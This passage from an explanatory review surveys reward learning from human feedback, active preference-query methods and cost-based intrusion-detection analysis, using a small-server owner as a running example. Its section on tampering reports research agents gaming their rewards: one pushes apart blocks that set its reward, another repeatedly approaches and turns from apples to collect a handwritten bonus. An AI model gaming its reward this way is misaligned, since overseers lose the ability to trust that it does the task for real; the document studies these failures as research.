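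Leike and Reddy acknowledge that environment models can be hard to obtain when the dynamics are complex and the agent sees only images. They tested ReQueST only in simulations with fairly simple dynamics, and propose three-dimensional environments as a next step.

### People instead of programs

Rahtz and colleagues took that step, and human contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the labels. The agent moves around a small 3D arena, which it sees in first person. It has to eat two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is unsafe.

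Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and try everything without falling off. Their 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million frames, trained the dynamics model. One contractor then spent ten hours, about 6% of the 170-hour total, giving feedback on what was good or bad in imagined video clips. On a server, the owner might need to supply only this feedback, and the data for the dynamics model could come from whoever knows how the machine behaves.

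The contractor drew a curve under each clip, rating how well the agent was doing at each moment from −1 to 1, instead of choosing one of three labels. Of the 700 clips, 500 showed random behaviour, 100 came from a search for high predicted reward, and 100 came from a search for low predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues left out the searches for disagreement and novelty. They also searched only over actions and used the dynamics model to generate the pictures, so there was no λ to set.

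The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent acting at random ate one and went over the edge in about half of the runs. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learned from the true rewards by trial and error, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, depending on the arena, and all of them were falls by contractors while they were exploring.

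The agent might have avoided the edge only because a few contractors had fallen off it, which gave the dynamics model examples of falling. To test this, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the dynamics model, collected new feedback on its clips, and retrained the reward model. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is the best evidence so far for Leike and Reddy's answer about safe demonstrations, though it comes from a task where danger has a visible border. The contractors had walked near the edge many times, and the labels penalised both approaching it and going over.

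Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies to some extent on such near-unsafe states. But a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. For such cases, they suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model's predictions carry over. The server owner's danger seems closer to the cup than to the cliff, since one wrong command can publish a database. A practice copy filled with invented customers would serve the same purpose as the plastic cups.

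#### Tampering and a badly written bonus

A second version of the arena tests whether an agent interferes with its own reward. Two red blocks stand in the arena, and the distance between them determines the agent's reward. The standard agent pushed them as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the run, and barely learned the task. ReQueST's agent did not depend on the blocks for its reward, because its reward model penalised touching them. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it touched blocks more often than the agent in the other arena fell off the edge.

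The agent still found another way to cheat. The contractor's curve rose as the agent approached an apple, so an agent following only the curve would have walked up to an apple and stood there. To make it eat, the researchers added a handwritten bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, looking back and doing it again. The imagined clips could have corrected a mistake in the learned reward, but this mistake was in the handwritten bonus rule.

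The original three labels worked much worse here, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. A curve gives partial credit for getting nearer, which makes the rare event easier to find. A server owner could perhaps draw a curve that falls as an intruder gets closer to the customer records, but she would have to judge how close is too close.

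#### Whose priorities the labels contained

The contractors were real people, but they applied the researchers' priorities rather than their own. The instructions specified how high to draw the curve for an apple at each distance and required the lowest possible value whenever the agent was too close to danger. They also explained that avoiding danger mattered more than eating. The experiment therefore shows that a person can pass on a known rule by judging imagined clips, but not that the clips help someone work out a trade-off she hasn't been given.

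When a clip was too blurred to interpret, the contractor was told to draw zero, the same value as for an empty stretch of floor. Such clips occurred because the dynamics model was imperfect. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips could turn into a jumble of colours. The instruction would be risky in an agent for a real user, because unfamiliar dangers may produce the worst pictures if the model has little data about them, and they would then be recorded as neutral. A separate label for "I can't tell" would avoid that.

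The agent's performance improved with feedback on more clips but levelled off after roughly 250, while the dynamics model kept improving gradually with more trajectories. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of the reward model's mistakes came from the poor quality of the imagined pictures. If so, asking the user more questions would not have addressed the main cause.

The researchers also had trouble judging whether the agent was ready. The learned simulator neither stayed coherent for a whole run nor matched the arena closely enough for a user to check the agent by watching it act there first. The reward model's error on clips held back for testing was also a poor predictor of the agent's performance. In the end, the researchers chose the reward model's training settings by how well the agent performed in the "real" arena, which they note nobody could do in the real world. On a physical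 robot, this would have meant trying out agents not yet known to be safe.

Planning was also slow. The agent compared 128 imagined sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and planned again. A run of 900 steps, about 15 seconds of play, took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. Faster hardware can help with this, but the method also requires a person to recognise an unsafe state when she sees one, and that requirement is harder to remove. Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable for present tasks but warn that a more capable system might tamper in ways people can't recognise. A shop owner reading a server log may already be unable to recognise tampering.

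### Recorded, simulated and written cases

An agent can instead ask the user about behaviour that has already happened. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) takes its questions from existing recordings, which may come from other tasks in the same environment. The method uses the answers to learn a distribution over reward functions, then trains an agent on the recordings without needing an accurate simulator or further contact with the environment. In tests, the agent could learn tasks that the recordings did not explicitly demonstrate.

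Every question is then realistic, so the owner doesn't have to interpret an unclear example, such as a blurred apple. But the questions can only cover what is in the pool. If the firm has never had a break-in, its own records can't provide one for the owner to judge, though another firm's might.

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace and Schölkopf (2024) return to imagined behaviour but trust the environment model less. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learns the model from recorded data and collects the user's preferences about simulated trajectories. It chooses questions optimistically, favouring trajectories that might be part of the best policy. It is also pessimistic about parts of the environment that the data doesn't cover, assuming that an unfamiliar action may turn out badly, which discourages the agent from exploiting mistakes in its own model.

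Pace and Schölkopf prove guarantees on how much data the algorithm needs, which depend on how well the recordings cover the best policy. The recordings don't have to cover every bad action the agent could take. But even this weaker requirement may be too strong for the server, because the best policy includes the right response to a first break-in, which the recordings may not show. Pessimism could also make the agent avoid an unfamiliar response that the owner would want, such as cutting the service for the first time.

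Language models can also supply hypothetical cases, because they can describe an event without a simulator to draw it. The server agent could ask, "An unknown account has copied 200 customer records. Cutting the service now would stop the copying but lose about 30 orders. Should I do it?" If the owner says no, the agent can ask again with 20,000 records. A few such changes would show roughly where her answer switches, which gives the exchange rate between records and orders that three labels can't express. The agent can also make each case set one danger against the other.

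The trade-off between realistic and informative cases also applies to text, where it is harder to control. The probability a language model assigns to a passage depends on how common the wording is as well as how likely the event is. A story about stolen card numbers may read well even if the firm has never stored any, and the owner would then be judging a danger she doesn't face. The agent should at least check each case against what it knows about the machine.

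The wording of a case also determines which consequences the owner hears about. "Cut the service" and "cut the service and miss the Mother's Day orders" may describe the same action, but she might approve only the first. Adding the consequences helps her judge the action, but her answer then depends on the agent's predictions. If the agent tells her that cutting the service will stop the intruder, but the intruder has already left with the records, she has agreed to lose a night's orders for nothing.

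## Choosing the next question

A language model could write hundreds of cases about a break-in, but the owner might answer only ten. *Active preference learning* is a family of methods for choosing those ten. For each question, the agent shows the user two trajectories and she picks the one she prefers. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed an influential version in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* and tested it on simulated driving. They point out that people often find it hard to demonstrate a manoeuvre or to say how much reward it deserves, so choosing between two examples may be easier.

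### One turn of the loop

These methods usually assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as hours of outage and records leaked. The user's priorities are the weights, and the agent learns them as follows:

1. Hold a belief over the weights, usually in the form of many sampled candidates.
2. Score possible comparisons with an acquisition function.
3. Ask the comparison with the highest score.
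4. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability it gave to the user's answer, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat until no question is worth the trouble of answering it.

Suppose an intruder is copying the customer database. The agent can cut the service for three hours, which saves the records, or leave it running and lose 100 records. The nightly backup, which slows the site, runs either way. The agent is considering three reward functions and thinks them equally likely:

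| Candidate | An hour of outage | 100 leaked records | A slow night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders first | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Records first | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Records and speed | −1 | −5 | −7 |

The agent asks whether the owner would rather have a three-hour outage or 100 leaked records. Under "orders first", the outage scores −3 and the leak −1, so the logistic formula with σ = 1 gives her a 12% chance of picking the outage. Under the other two, the leak scores −5 and that chance is 88%. If she picks the outage, the probability of "orders first" falls from 33% to 6% and the others rise to 47% each. The agent then cuts the service, as it would have done without asking. If she picks the leak, the probability of "orders first" rises to 79% and the agent leaves the service running.

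### Four ways to pick a question

The agent could have asked other questions. The table scores three of them.

| Question | Volume removed | Information about the reward function | Information about which response is better | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: a three-hour outage from 2:00 or from 2:01? | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Leak: a three-hour outage or 100 leaked records? | 0.47 | 0.43 bits | 0.43 bits | 26 minutes of outage |
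| Backup: a four-hour outage or a slow night? | 0.45 | 0.66 bits | 0.17 bits | 0 |

#### Removing the most hypotheses

Before rescaling, an answer shrinks the total probability of the candidates, because it multiplies each one by a number below 1. Sadigh and colleagues choose the question expected to shrink the total most, which they call maximum volume removal. If p̄(q) is the average probability, across the candidates, that the user picks option q, the score is

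1 − Σ_q p̄(q)²

For two options, this reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the agent gives each answer a 50% chance. That can happen because the candidates disagree, or because the options are so alike that every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance. The rule therefore picks the timing question, even though the agent can't learn anything from the answer.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal. It argues that the method has worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at a more useful one. Even then, the options can be hard to tell apart. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

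#### Gaining information from easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead. With H for uncertainty in bits, the score is

H(p̄) − average over candidates w of H(P(answer | w))

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is how unsure the user would be of her answer, averaged over the priorities she might have. A good question therefore has an answer that the agent can't predict but the user can give easily. The difference between the two terms is the same quantity as the disagreement between reward models that ReQueST can search for. The timing question scores zero because its two terms are equal. The backup question scores highest because, under each candidate, one option is better by 3, compared with 2 for the leak question, so the owner is less likely to pick the wrong option.

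Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with real people, 15 in two simulations and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. This is better evidence than most of the field has, because tests with simulated users can't show how hard people find it to compare two nearly identical clips.

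The same paper proposes subtracting a penalty for each question from its information gain and stopping when every question scores below zero. To set the penalty, the designer has to express the user's time in bits, which is awkward because a bit of information about backups may be worth much less to her than a bit about leaks.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this rule is optimal, but it assumes the later questions are fixed in advance. In practice, an agent picks each question after hearing the last answer, and that answer can make a later question more informative than any available now. Suppose four candidates are equally likely. The agent can ask which of two pairs contains the right one and get an answer that is right 97% of the time, or it can ask whether candidate 1 is right, or whether candidate 3 is, and get an answer that is always right. Each question gains about 0.81 bits,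 so if each costs 0.82, the rule stops before asking anything. But asking about the pairs first, and then about whichever of candidates 1 and 3 is in the likelier pair, gains 1.80 bits for a total cost of 1.64.

#### Comparing reward functions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, also score questions by information gain, but they ask the user to choose between reward functions. She can judge each one by the behaviour it would produce in a practice situation. If r is her true reward function, the method assumes that

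P(she picks reward function w) ∝ exp(β × the value under r of the behaviour that w produces)

where a higher β means a more careful choice.

In the paper's example, Alice wants an agent to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the agent picks the right practice flight, but doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the agent later buys one. Active inverse reward design would have had her choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but choosing the $8 flight reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

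In simulations, several small questions of this kind led to better choices in new situations than asking once for the best reward function out of thousands. The advantage appeared after as few as five questions. In another version, the user sets the weight of one feature while the others stay fixed. Mindermann and colleagues did not test either version on people.

If the break-in is the practice situation, "orders first" leaves the service running and the other two candidates cut it. Asking the owner to choose between "orders first" and "records first" is the leak question in another form. Asking her to choose between "records first" and "records and speed" is useless because both lead to the same behaviour. To learn what she thinks of slow nights, the agent would need a practice situation in which the backup was optional. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the method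 can't learn the weight of a feature missing from the practice environment.

#### Separating the policies that might be best

The backup question has the highest information gain, but its answer can't improve the agent's response to the intruder, because the agent cuts the service whatever the owner says. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method meant to avoid such questions. In its example, a robot collects food but has time for only a few items. Both of the routes that might be best pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

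To find such questions in general, the method repeatedly samples a reward function from the agent's belief and works out the best policy for it. This produces a set of policies that might be best. If G(π) is the total reward the agent expects from policy π, the method then makes two choices:

- the two policies π₁ and π₂ with the most uncertain difference G(π₁) − G(π₂)
- the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference

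On the server, the two policies are cutting the service and leaving it running, and the slow night cancels out when they are compared. The method picks the leak question. The backup question still gets 0.17 bits because the only candidate that heavily penalizes slow nights also heavily penalizes leaks, so an answer about one is weak evidence about the other.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers. In one task, a swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, its policy fell short of the best one by 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to learn the whole reward function. But the method did only slightly better than ordinary information gain in a driving task, and worse than random questions in a few standard robot tasks. It also took about 40 hours of computing in the swimming task, while the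 simpler methods took two or three.

Another drawback of a narrow focus is that the agent will know nothing about slow nights if the owner later lets it decide when to run backups. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward model for use in other environments. The agent may also ask about rare events less than the owner would like, because the difference between two policies weights each state by how often they are expected to visit it. It will then ask about a break-in only if it is very unsure how bad one would be.

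### When the user's examples left something out

An agent rarely starts with equal odds. It may have watched the user first, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) argues that the agent should take such demonstrations into account before choosing any comparisons. But a person demonstrating a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop and barely notice how close it comes to a bystander. The robot could conclude that she doesn't mind hot coffee near people, and would then have to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

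Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the demonstrations to choose what to ask about. Their method, which builds on their earlier work, sorts the features into three groups. A test based on variation in the demonstrations separates the features the person taught well from the *underspecified* ones, which matter but which she taught poorly. A language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, by classifying each feature ten times and taking the majority answer.

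The method then summarises what the demonstrations suggest about the weights as a bell-shaped distribution and edits it to make an *informed prior*, the belief with which the questioning starts:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the estimated weights and their uncertainty.
- For underspecified features, it discards the estimates and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it centres the weights on zero. The distribution is narrower when more of the language model's ten votes call the feature irrelevant.

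The agent then chooses the question with the highest information gain, as defined by Bıyık and colleagues. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so most of the questions should be about them. The agent can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it when she compares the two trajectories.

In simulations of a robot arm, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions. The explanations had mixed effects. When the simulated user considered only the underspecified feature, the robot learned about that feature quickly but not how to balance it against the other features. Adding explanations to standard active learning eventually worsened the results.

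#### The user study

Twelve participants then each tried the standard and the informed prior, both with and without explanations. For each of the four combinations, they answered ten questions about keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop and ten about keeping it away from a person.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the learned reward function | Supported (p < 0.001) |
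| Explanations improve the learned reward function | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations make questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| Explanations make the purpose of questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| Explanations help people feel they can express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
| People prefer to have explanations | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

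The prior and the explanations helped about equally on their own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, while the prior didn't change it. With only twelve people, the last two results are weak evidence that explanations don't matter to users, and the average rankings favoured explanations. One participant liked having a cue about what to look at. Another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, a difficulty that also appeared in the simulations.

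The study tested only part of the method. A program supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which features were underspecified, so the results don't show how well it would find them in a real person's demonstrations. The participants also received the four objectives in advance, so they passed on someone else's priorities, as did the contractor who rated Rahtz and colleagues' clips.

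#### The robot study

Merker and colleagues also had a physical arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. All the learning took place in a simulated copy of the kitchen, and the arm carried out only the top-rated movements after ten questions. With the informed prior, it stayed clear of both the cat and the stove and pointed the blade away from the cat, whichever feature the demonstrations had underspecified. With the standard prior, it carried the knife closer to the cat or the stove, whichever the demonstrations had neglected.

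When the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, even random questions led to similar behaviour. Merker and colleagues say this is partly because the pool of movements contained so many blade angles that almost any comparison gave information about the preferred direction. Choosing questions well is probably more valuable when the relevant comparisons are rare, as they would be for an agent that draws its questions from a server's ordinary logs.

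The language-model filter may be risky for such an agent. Its instructions are to count a feature as relevant only if ignoring it would "commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and to count unclear cases as irrelevant. That makes sense for apples on a table, but ignoring the risk of a leak does no harm on most nights, so the filter might classify it as irrelevant. The agent would then start fairly confident that the owner doesn't care about leaks, and would have little reason to ask.

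### When random questions do as well or better

All these methods use earlier answers to choose the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when those answers are a poor guide, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated people choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared random questions with two active methods. One method chose questions using a form of information gain, and the other asked about the pair of patients that was hardest for the current model to separate. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions.

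#### Unstable preferences

In some simulations, the person's priorities changed after 10, 20 or 30 answers. She might start considering only the feature that had mattered most to her, consider more features than before, or adopt entirely new weights. In Keswani and colleagues' 2025 kidney study, some real participants similarly simplified their reasoning, while others kept changing their weights.

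With five features, information gain usually recovered and overtook random questions within 10 to 20 answers of the change. With ten features and a later change, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

The server example suggests why. After the owner picks the outage over the leak, asking the leak question again would gain only 0.12 bits, while the backup question would gain 0.72, so an information-gain agent moves on to backups. If the owner then loses a week's orders to a false alarm and decides that orders matter more, the agent has little reason to return to the leak question, which would reveal the change. An agent that picked at random among the three questions would ask about leaks a third of the time.

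#### A wrong model of the user

The methods in the simulations assumed that people add up weighted features. Some of the simulated people instead used rules such as "prefer patients over 50", or gave a patient's dependants more weight if the patient was young. Others considered features that the agent couldn't see. The further a person's reasoning was from the assumed model, the smaller the advantage of active learning. For people who used rules and considered few features, the active methods did about as well as random questions, or worse.

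This could easily happen with the server. The owner might tolerate a leak of email addresses but no leak of medical notes, however small. An agent that models leaks only by the number of records could choose its questions very efficiently and still end up with an average of the two attitudes that fits neither.

#### Noisy answers

The effect of noise depended on its source. If a person had stable weights but sometimes made mistakes when two patients seemed about equally deserving, choosing questions by information gain still beat choosing them at random, after as few as 20 answers. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage at any level of noise.

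#### Possible remedies

Keswani and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- If early answers are unreliable, the agent can discard the first few or give recent answers more weight.
- If people combine features in complicated ways, it can use a more flexible model and penalise complexity that the answers don't support.
- If answers are noisy, it can borrow active-learning methods that tolerate noise.

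They didn't test any of these, and they note that most require the designer to know in advance which problem a user will have. Discarding early answers, for example, wastes effort if the user was sure of her priorities from the start. Fitting a more flexible model also requires more answers.

Other work provides indirect evidence. Bıyık and colleagues let simulated users answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Allowing that answer should help with mistakes when two options are close, but not with changing priorities. Merker and colleagues show with their informed prior that an agent can benefit from discarding the unreliable part of what it has learned. But their method relies on signs of inattention in demonstrations, and an owner who has changed her mind may have been paying full attention both before and after the change.

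As a simple precaution, the agent could occasionally repeat an old question, even when its expected information gain is low. The 2024 simulations don't include such repeats, so they don't show how often an agent should do this. Asking the server owner about the leak again every few months would add little work for the owner and could reveal a change that the scoring rule gives the agent almost no reason to look for.

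## What a security alert is worth to a particular user

Once the agent knows how the owner compares a leak with an outage, it can work out what the server's alerts are worth to her. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) gives the calculation for software that watches a computer or network and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. The paper was written for administrators who choose and adjust these detectors, but an agent that acts on the alarms needs the same calculation.

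### From an alarm to a decision

The calculation needs four numbers:

- p, the probability that a session (one attempt to use the system) is an intrusion, before the detector has reported on it
- D, the detection rate, which is the probability of an alarm during an intrusion
- α, the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm during a harmless session
- C, the *cost ratio*, which is the cost of ignoring a real intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm

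The agent can estimate the first three from records and tests, but C depends on the owner. The cost of a false alarm includes the responder's time and the slow or interrupted service in the meantime. The cost of ignoring an intrusion includes the damage the intruder does before anyone notices and the work of restoring the system. Ulvila and Gaffney advise each organisation to estimate its own costs and to use industry surveys only as a rough guide. The server owner might learn from a survey what a clean-up costs, but not how much she minds her customers' addresses getting out.

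Ulvila and Gaffney model the problem as a decision tree. The detector raises an alarm or stays silent, the agent responds or does nothing, and the session turns out to be an intrusion or harmless. Responding to a harmless session costs 1, which sets the unit, and ignoring an intrusion costs C. Correct decisions cost nothing in the basic version.

The agent works backwards through the tree. Suppose the probability of an intrusion after an alarm is q. The expected cost is 1 − q for responding and Cq for ignoring the alarm, so the agent should respond when q is above 1/(1 + C). An owner whose cost ratio is 500 wants a response to any alarm with more than a 0.2% chance of being real. The threshold is 17% at a cost ratio of 5 and 50% at a cost ratio of 1.

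The expected cost per session with the detector is

min{C·D·p, α(1 − p)} + min{C(1 − D)p, (1 − α)(1 − p)}

The first term covers alarms and the second covers silence. Without the detector, the agent has to treat every session alike, and the expected cost is

min{Cp, 1 − p}

The difference between the two is the value of the detector. It is the same quantity as the value of information in the file example, written with costs instead of gains. If p is fixed, it can't be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem.

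### One day of alarms

Ulvila and Gaffney take p from a 1998 evaluation of detectors, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, that simulated traffic at an air force base. The simulation included 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions in one day, so p is about 0.0065%. They model one detector on a system from that evaluation. At a cost ratio of 500, its best setting detects 72% of intrusions and raises a false alarm in 0.015% of harmless sessions, and they calculate an expected cost of 0.009 per session.

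The paper doesn't give daily totals, but its formula and data imply that on an average day the detector would catch 31 intrusions, miss 12 and raise 99 false alarms. About 24% of its alarms would be real.

| Cost ratio | Daily cost without the detector | Daily cost with it | Daily saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| 5 | 215 | 159 | 56 |
| 500 | 21,500 | 6,119 | 15,381 |
| 15,000 | 645,000 | 180,699 | 464,301 |
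| 60,000 | 659,957 | 659,957 | 0 |

All costs are in units of one false alarm. At this setting, the detector is worth nothing to an owner whose cost ratio is below about 3.2, because she would rather the agent ignored every alarm. It is also worth nothing above about 55,000, because she would want a response to every session, with or without an alarm, which on the server would mean leaving the service off. The saving peaks at a ratio of about 15,300, where, without the detector, responding to every session and responding to none would have the same expected cost.

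The detector's sensitivity is adjustable, and its *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, curve shows the available pairs of detection and false-alarm rates. The least sensitive setting that Ulvila and Gaffney consider detects 60% of intrusions and would raise only 13 false alarms a day. With this setting, an owner with a cost ratio of 5 would save 116 a day, about twice as much as with the sensitive setting, and an owner with a ratio of 2 would save 38 instead of nothing. So the agent should know the cost ratio before it adjusts the detector or responds to an alarm.

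Ulvila and Gaffney reject two common ways of comparing detectors, by the area under the ROC curve or by the false-alarm rate alone, because both leave out the costs and the probability of an attack. They repeat the argument in *A Decision Analysis Method for Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems* (2004).

The basic calculation optimistically assumes that a response is immediate and fully effective. If cutting the service prevented only half the damage, responding to these alarms would be worthwhile only if the owner's cost ratio were above 6.4, rather than 3.2. The calculation also averages costs, so it suits a risk-neutral owner but not one who is especially worried about the worst case.

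### What it is worth to ask for the cost ratio

Suppose the detector is at the 72% setting and the agent thinks the owner's cost ratio is equally likely to be 500 or 2. The average is 251, so by default the agent responds to alarms. If it asks her and she answers 500, it keeps responding and gains nothing from having asked. If she answers 2, it stops responding. This avoids 99 false alarms a day but lets through 31 more intrusions, each as bad as 2 false alarms, for a net saving of 37 false-alarm costs. This answer has a 50% chance, so the question is worth about 19 false-alarm costs a day.

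The question is worth very little compared with the 15,400 a day that the detector saves an owner whose ratio is 500, even though the answer removes a full bit of uncertainty. The agent responds to alarms by default, which already protects the owner from the larger loss. She loses 37 a day if the agent responds to alarms and her ratio is 2, but 15,400 a day if it ignores them and her ratio is 500. Whatever the odds between these two ratios, the question is worth at most 37 a day.

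But she has to answer only once. If her priorities stay the same for a year, the expected saving is about 6,800 false-alarm costs, which almost certainly justifies a short question. If the agent can also adjust the detector, the value of asking doubles to about 38 false-alarm costs a day, because after hearing "2" the agent would switch to the least sensitive setting and respond to the few alarms that remained.

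#### Whose false alarm is the unit?

The figure of 19 assumes that a false alarm is equally bad under both hypotheses. On that assumption, the owner with a ratio of 2 minds leaks 250 times less than the owner with a ratio of 500. But she might instead mind leaks just as much and mind outages 250 times more. Both descriptions give the same ratio and therefore the same choices, so the agent could not tell which is right from how she responds to alarms.

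If the agent assumes instead that a leak is equally bad under both hypotheses, the question is worth about 4,600 a day, where one unit is how bad a false alarm is for the owner with a ratio of 500. This choice of assumption can also change the agent's default action. With a 70% probability on the ratio of 2, the agent responds to alarms if it assumes that false alarms are equally bad under both hypotheses, but ignores alarms if it assumes that leaks are.

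Boutilier (2003) points out this sensitivity in decisions that average over a person's possible utility functions. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, show that multiplying all the utilities under one hypothesis by 250 has the same effect on the agent's choices as making that hypothesis 250 times more probable relative to the others. They combine the probability and the scale into one number, which they call the hypothesis's *loudness*. They see no standard way for an agent learning someone else's preferences to say that the person would care twice as strongly under one hypothesis as under another. Comparing rival moral theories raised the same difficulty.

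For the florist, measuring losses in money is a reasonable solution. Her sales records show roughly what forty minutes without orders costs, so the agent can fix the cost of a false alarm in dollars and treat only the cost of a leak as unknown. This supports the figure of 19, provided a dollar matters equally to both of the owners she might be. The same approach would work less well for a clinic, where an outage would also keep some patients from reaching a doctor.

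### When most alarms are false

In the air force example, the detector raises a false alarm in only about one harmless session in 6,700, yet three-quarters of its alarms are false because harmless sessions are far more common than intrusions. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

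He then imagines a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million are suspicious. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm for one harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce this to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate limits how well a detector can perform.

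However, whether a 2% alarm is useless depends on the owner. By the threshold above, it is worth responding to for anyone whose cost ratio is above 49. Axelsson's concern is partly that people would soon ignore such alarms. He had no experiments on intrusion detection, so he drew on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. It suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

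*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites older reports that more than 90% of the alarms from typical detectors are false. It also describes experiments, with other kinds of alarm, in which people told that a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it at about those rates. Matching the response rate to the system's accuracy suits almost nobody. In the air force example, an owner with a cost ratio of 500 would save about 3,700 a day if someone responded to a random 24% of the alarms, compared with 15,400 if they responded to all of them. An owner with a ratio of 2 would want no responses.

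If the owner has to check the machine before the service can restart, the tenth false alarm in a week may well be a greater burden on her than the first. The formula counts every false alarm as equally bad, so the agent may also need to ask how well she tolerates repeated interruptions.

#### Waiting for a second signal

More evidence can make an alarm less ambiguous. Ulvila and Gaffney also analyse two detectors whose errors are independent. If both are copies of the detector in the example, a session that sets off both is almost certainly an intrusion, while a session that sets off only one has about an 8% chance of being an intrusion.

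At a cost ratio of 500, the owner wants a response to an alarm from either detector, so the second detector helps her catch more intrusions and lowers her daily cost from 6,119 to 1,884. At a ratio of 5, her threshold is 17%, so she wants a response only when both detectors raise an alarm. She then uses the second detector to confirm the first, and her daily cost falls from 159 to 104.

The agent can also wait to see what the suspicious user does next. Ogut, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, propose *waiting-time policies*, which set how long the defender waits after an alarm before acting on it. They calculate the optimal wait with dynamic programming, a method that accounts for later decisions when choosing the present one. Because the optimal policy is hard to implement in many situations, they also derive a simpler myopic policy.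 In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and outperformed common policies, such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

Waiting gives a real intruder more time, so the owner's cost ratio matters here as well. Suppose the next signal is as informative as an independent second detector. If it is silent, the probability of an intrusion falls from 24% to 8%, which still justifies a response at any cost ratio above about 11. Waiting would therefore not help an owner with a ratio of 500, but it might help one with a ratio of 5, because silence would change her decision.

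Real signals are rarely this independent. If a harmless backup script sets off a rule once, it will probably set it off again, so the second alarm adds very little information.

### Weak but plausible threats

The owner of several machines can use alerts to decide which one to clean first. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, model a defender who divides a fixed budget between preventing attacks and cleaning up after them. It works in two stages:

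1. The defender spends X_P on protecting each machine. If the attacker spends Y on that machine, the probability that the attack succeeds is Y / (Y + X_P).
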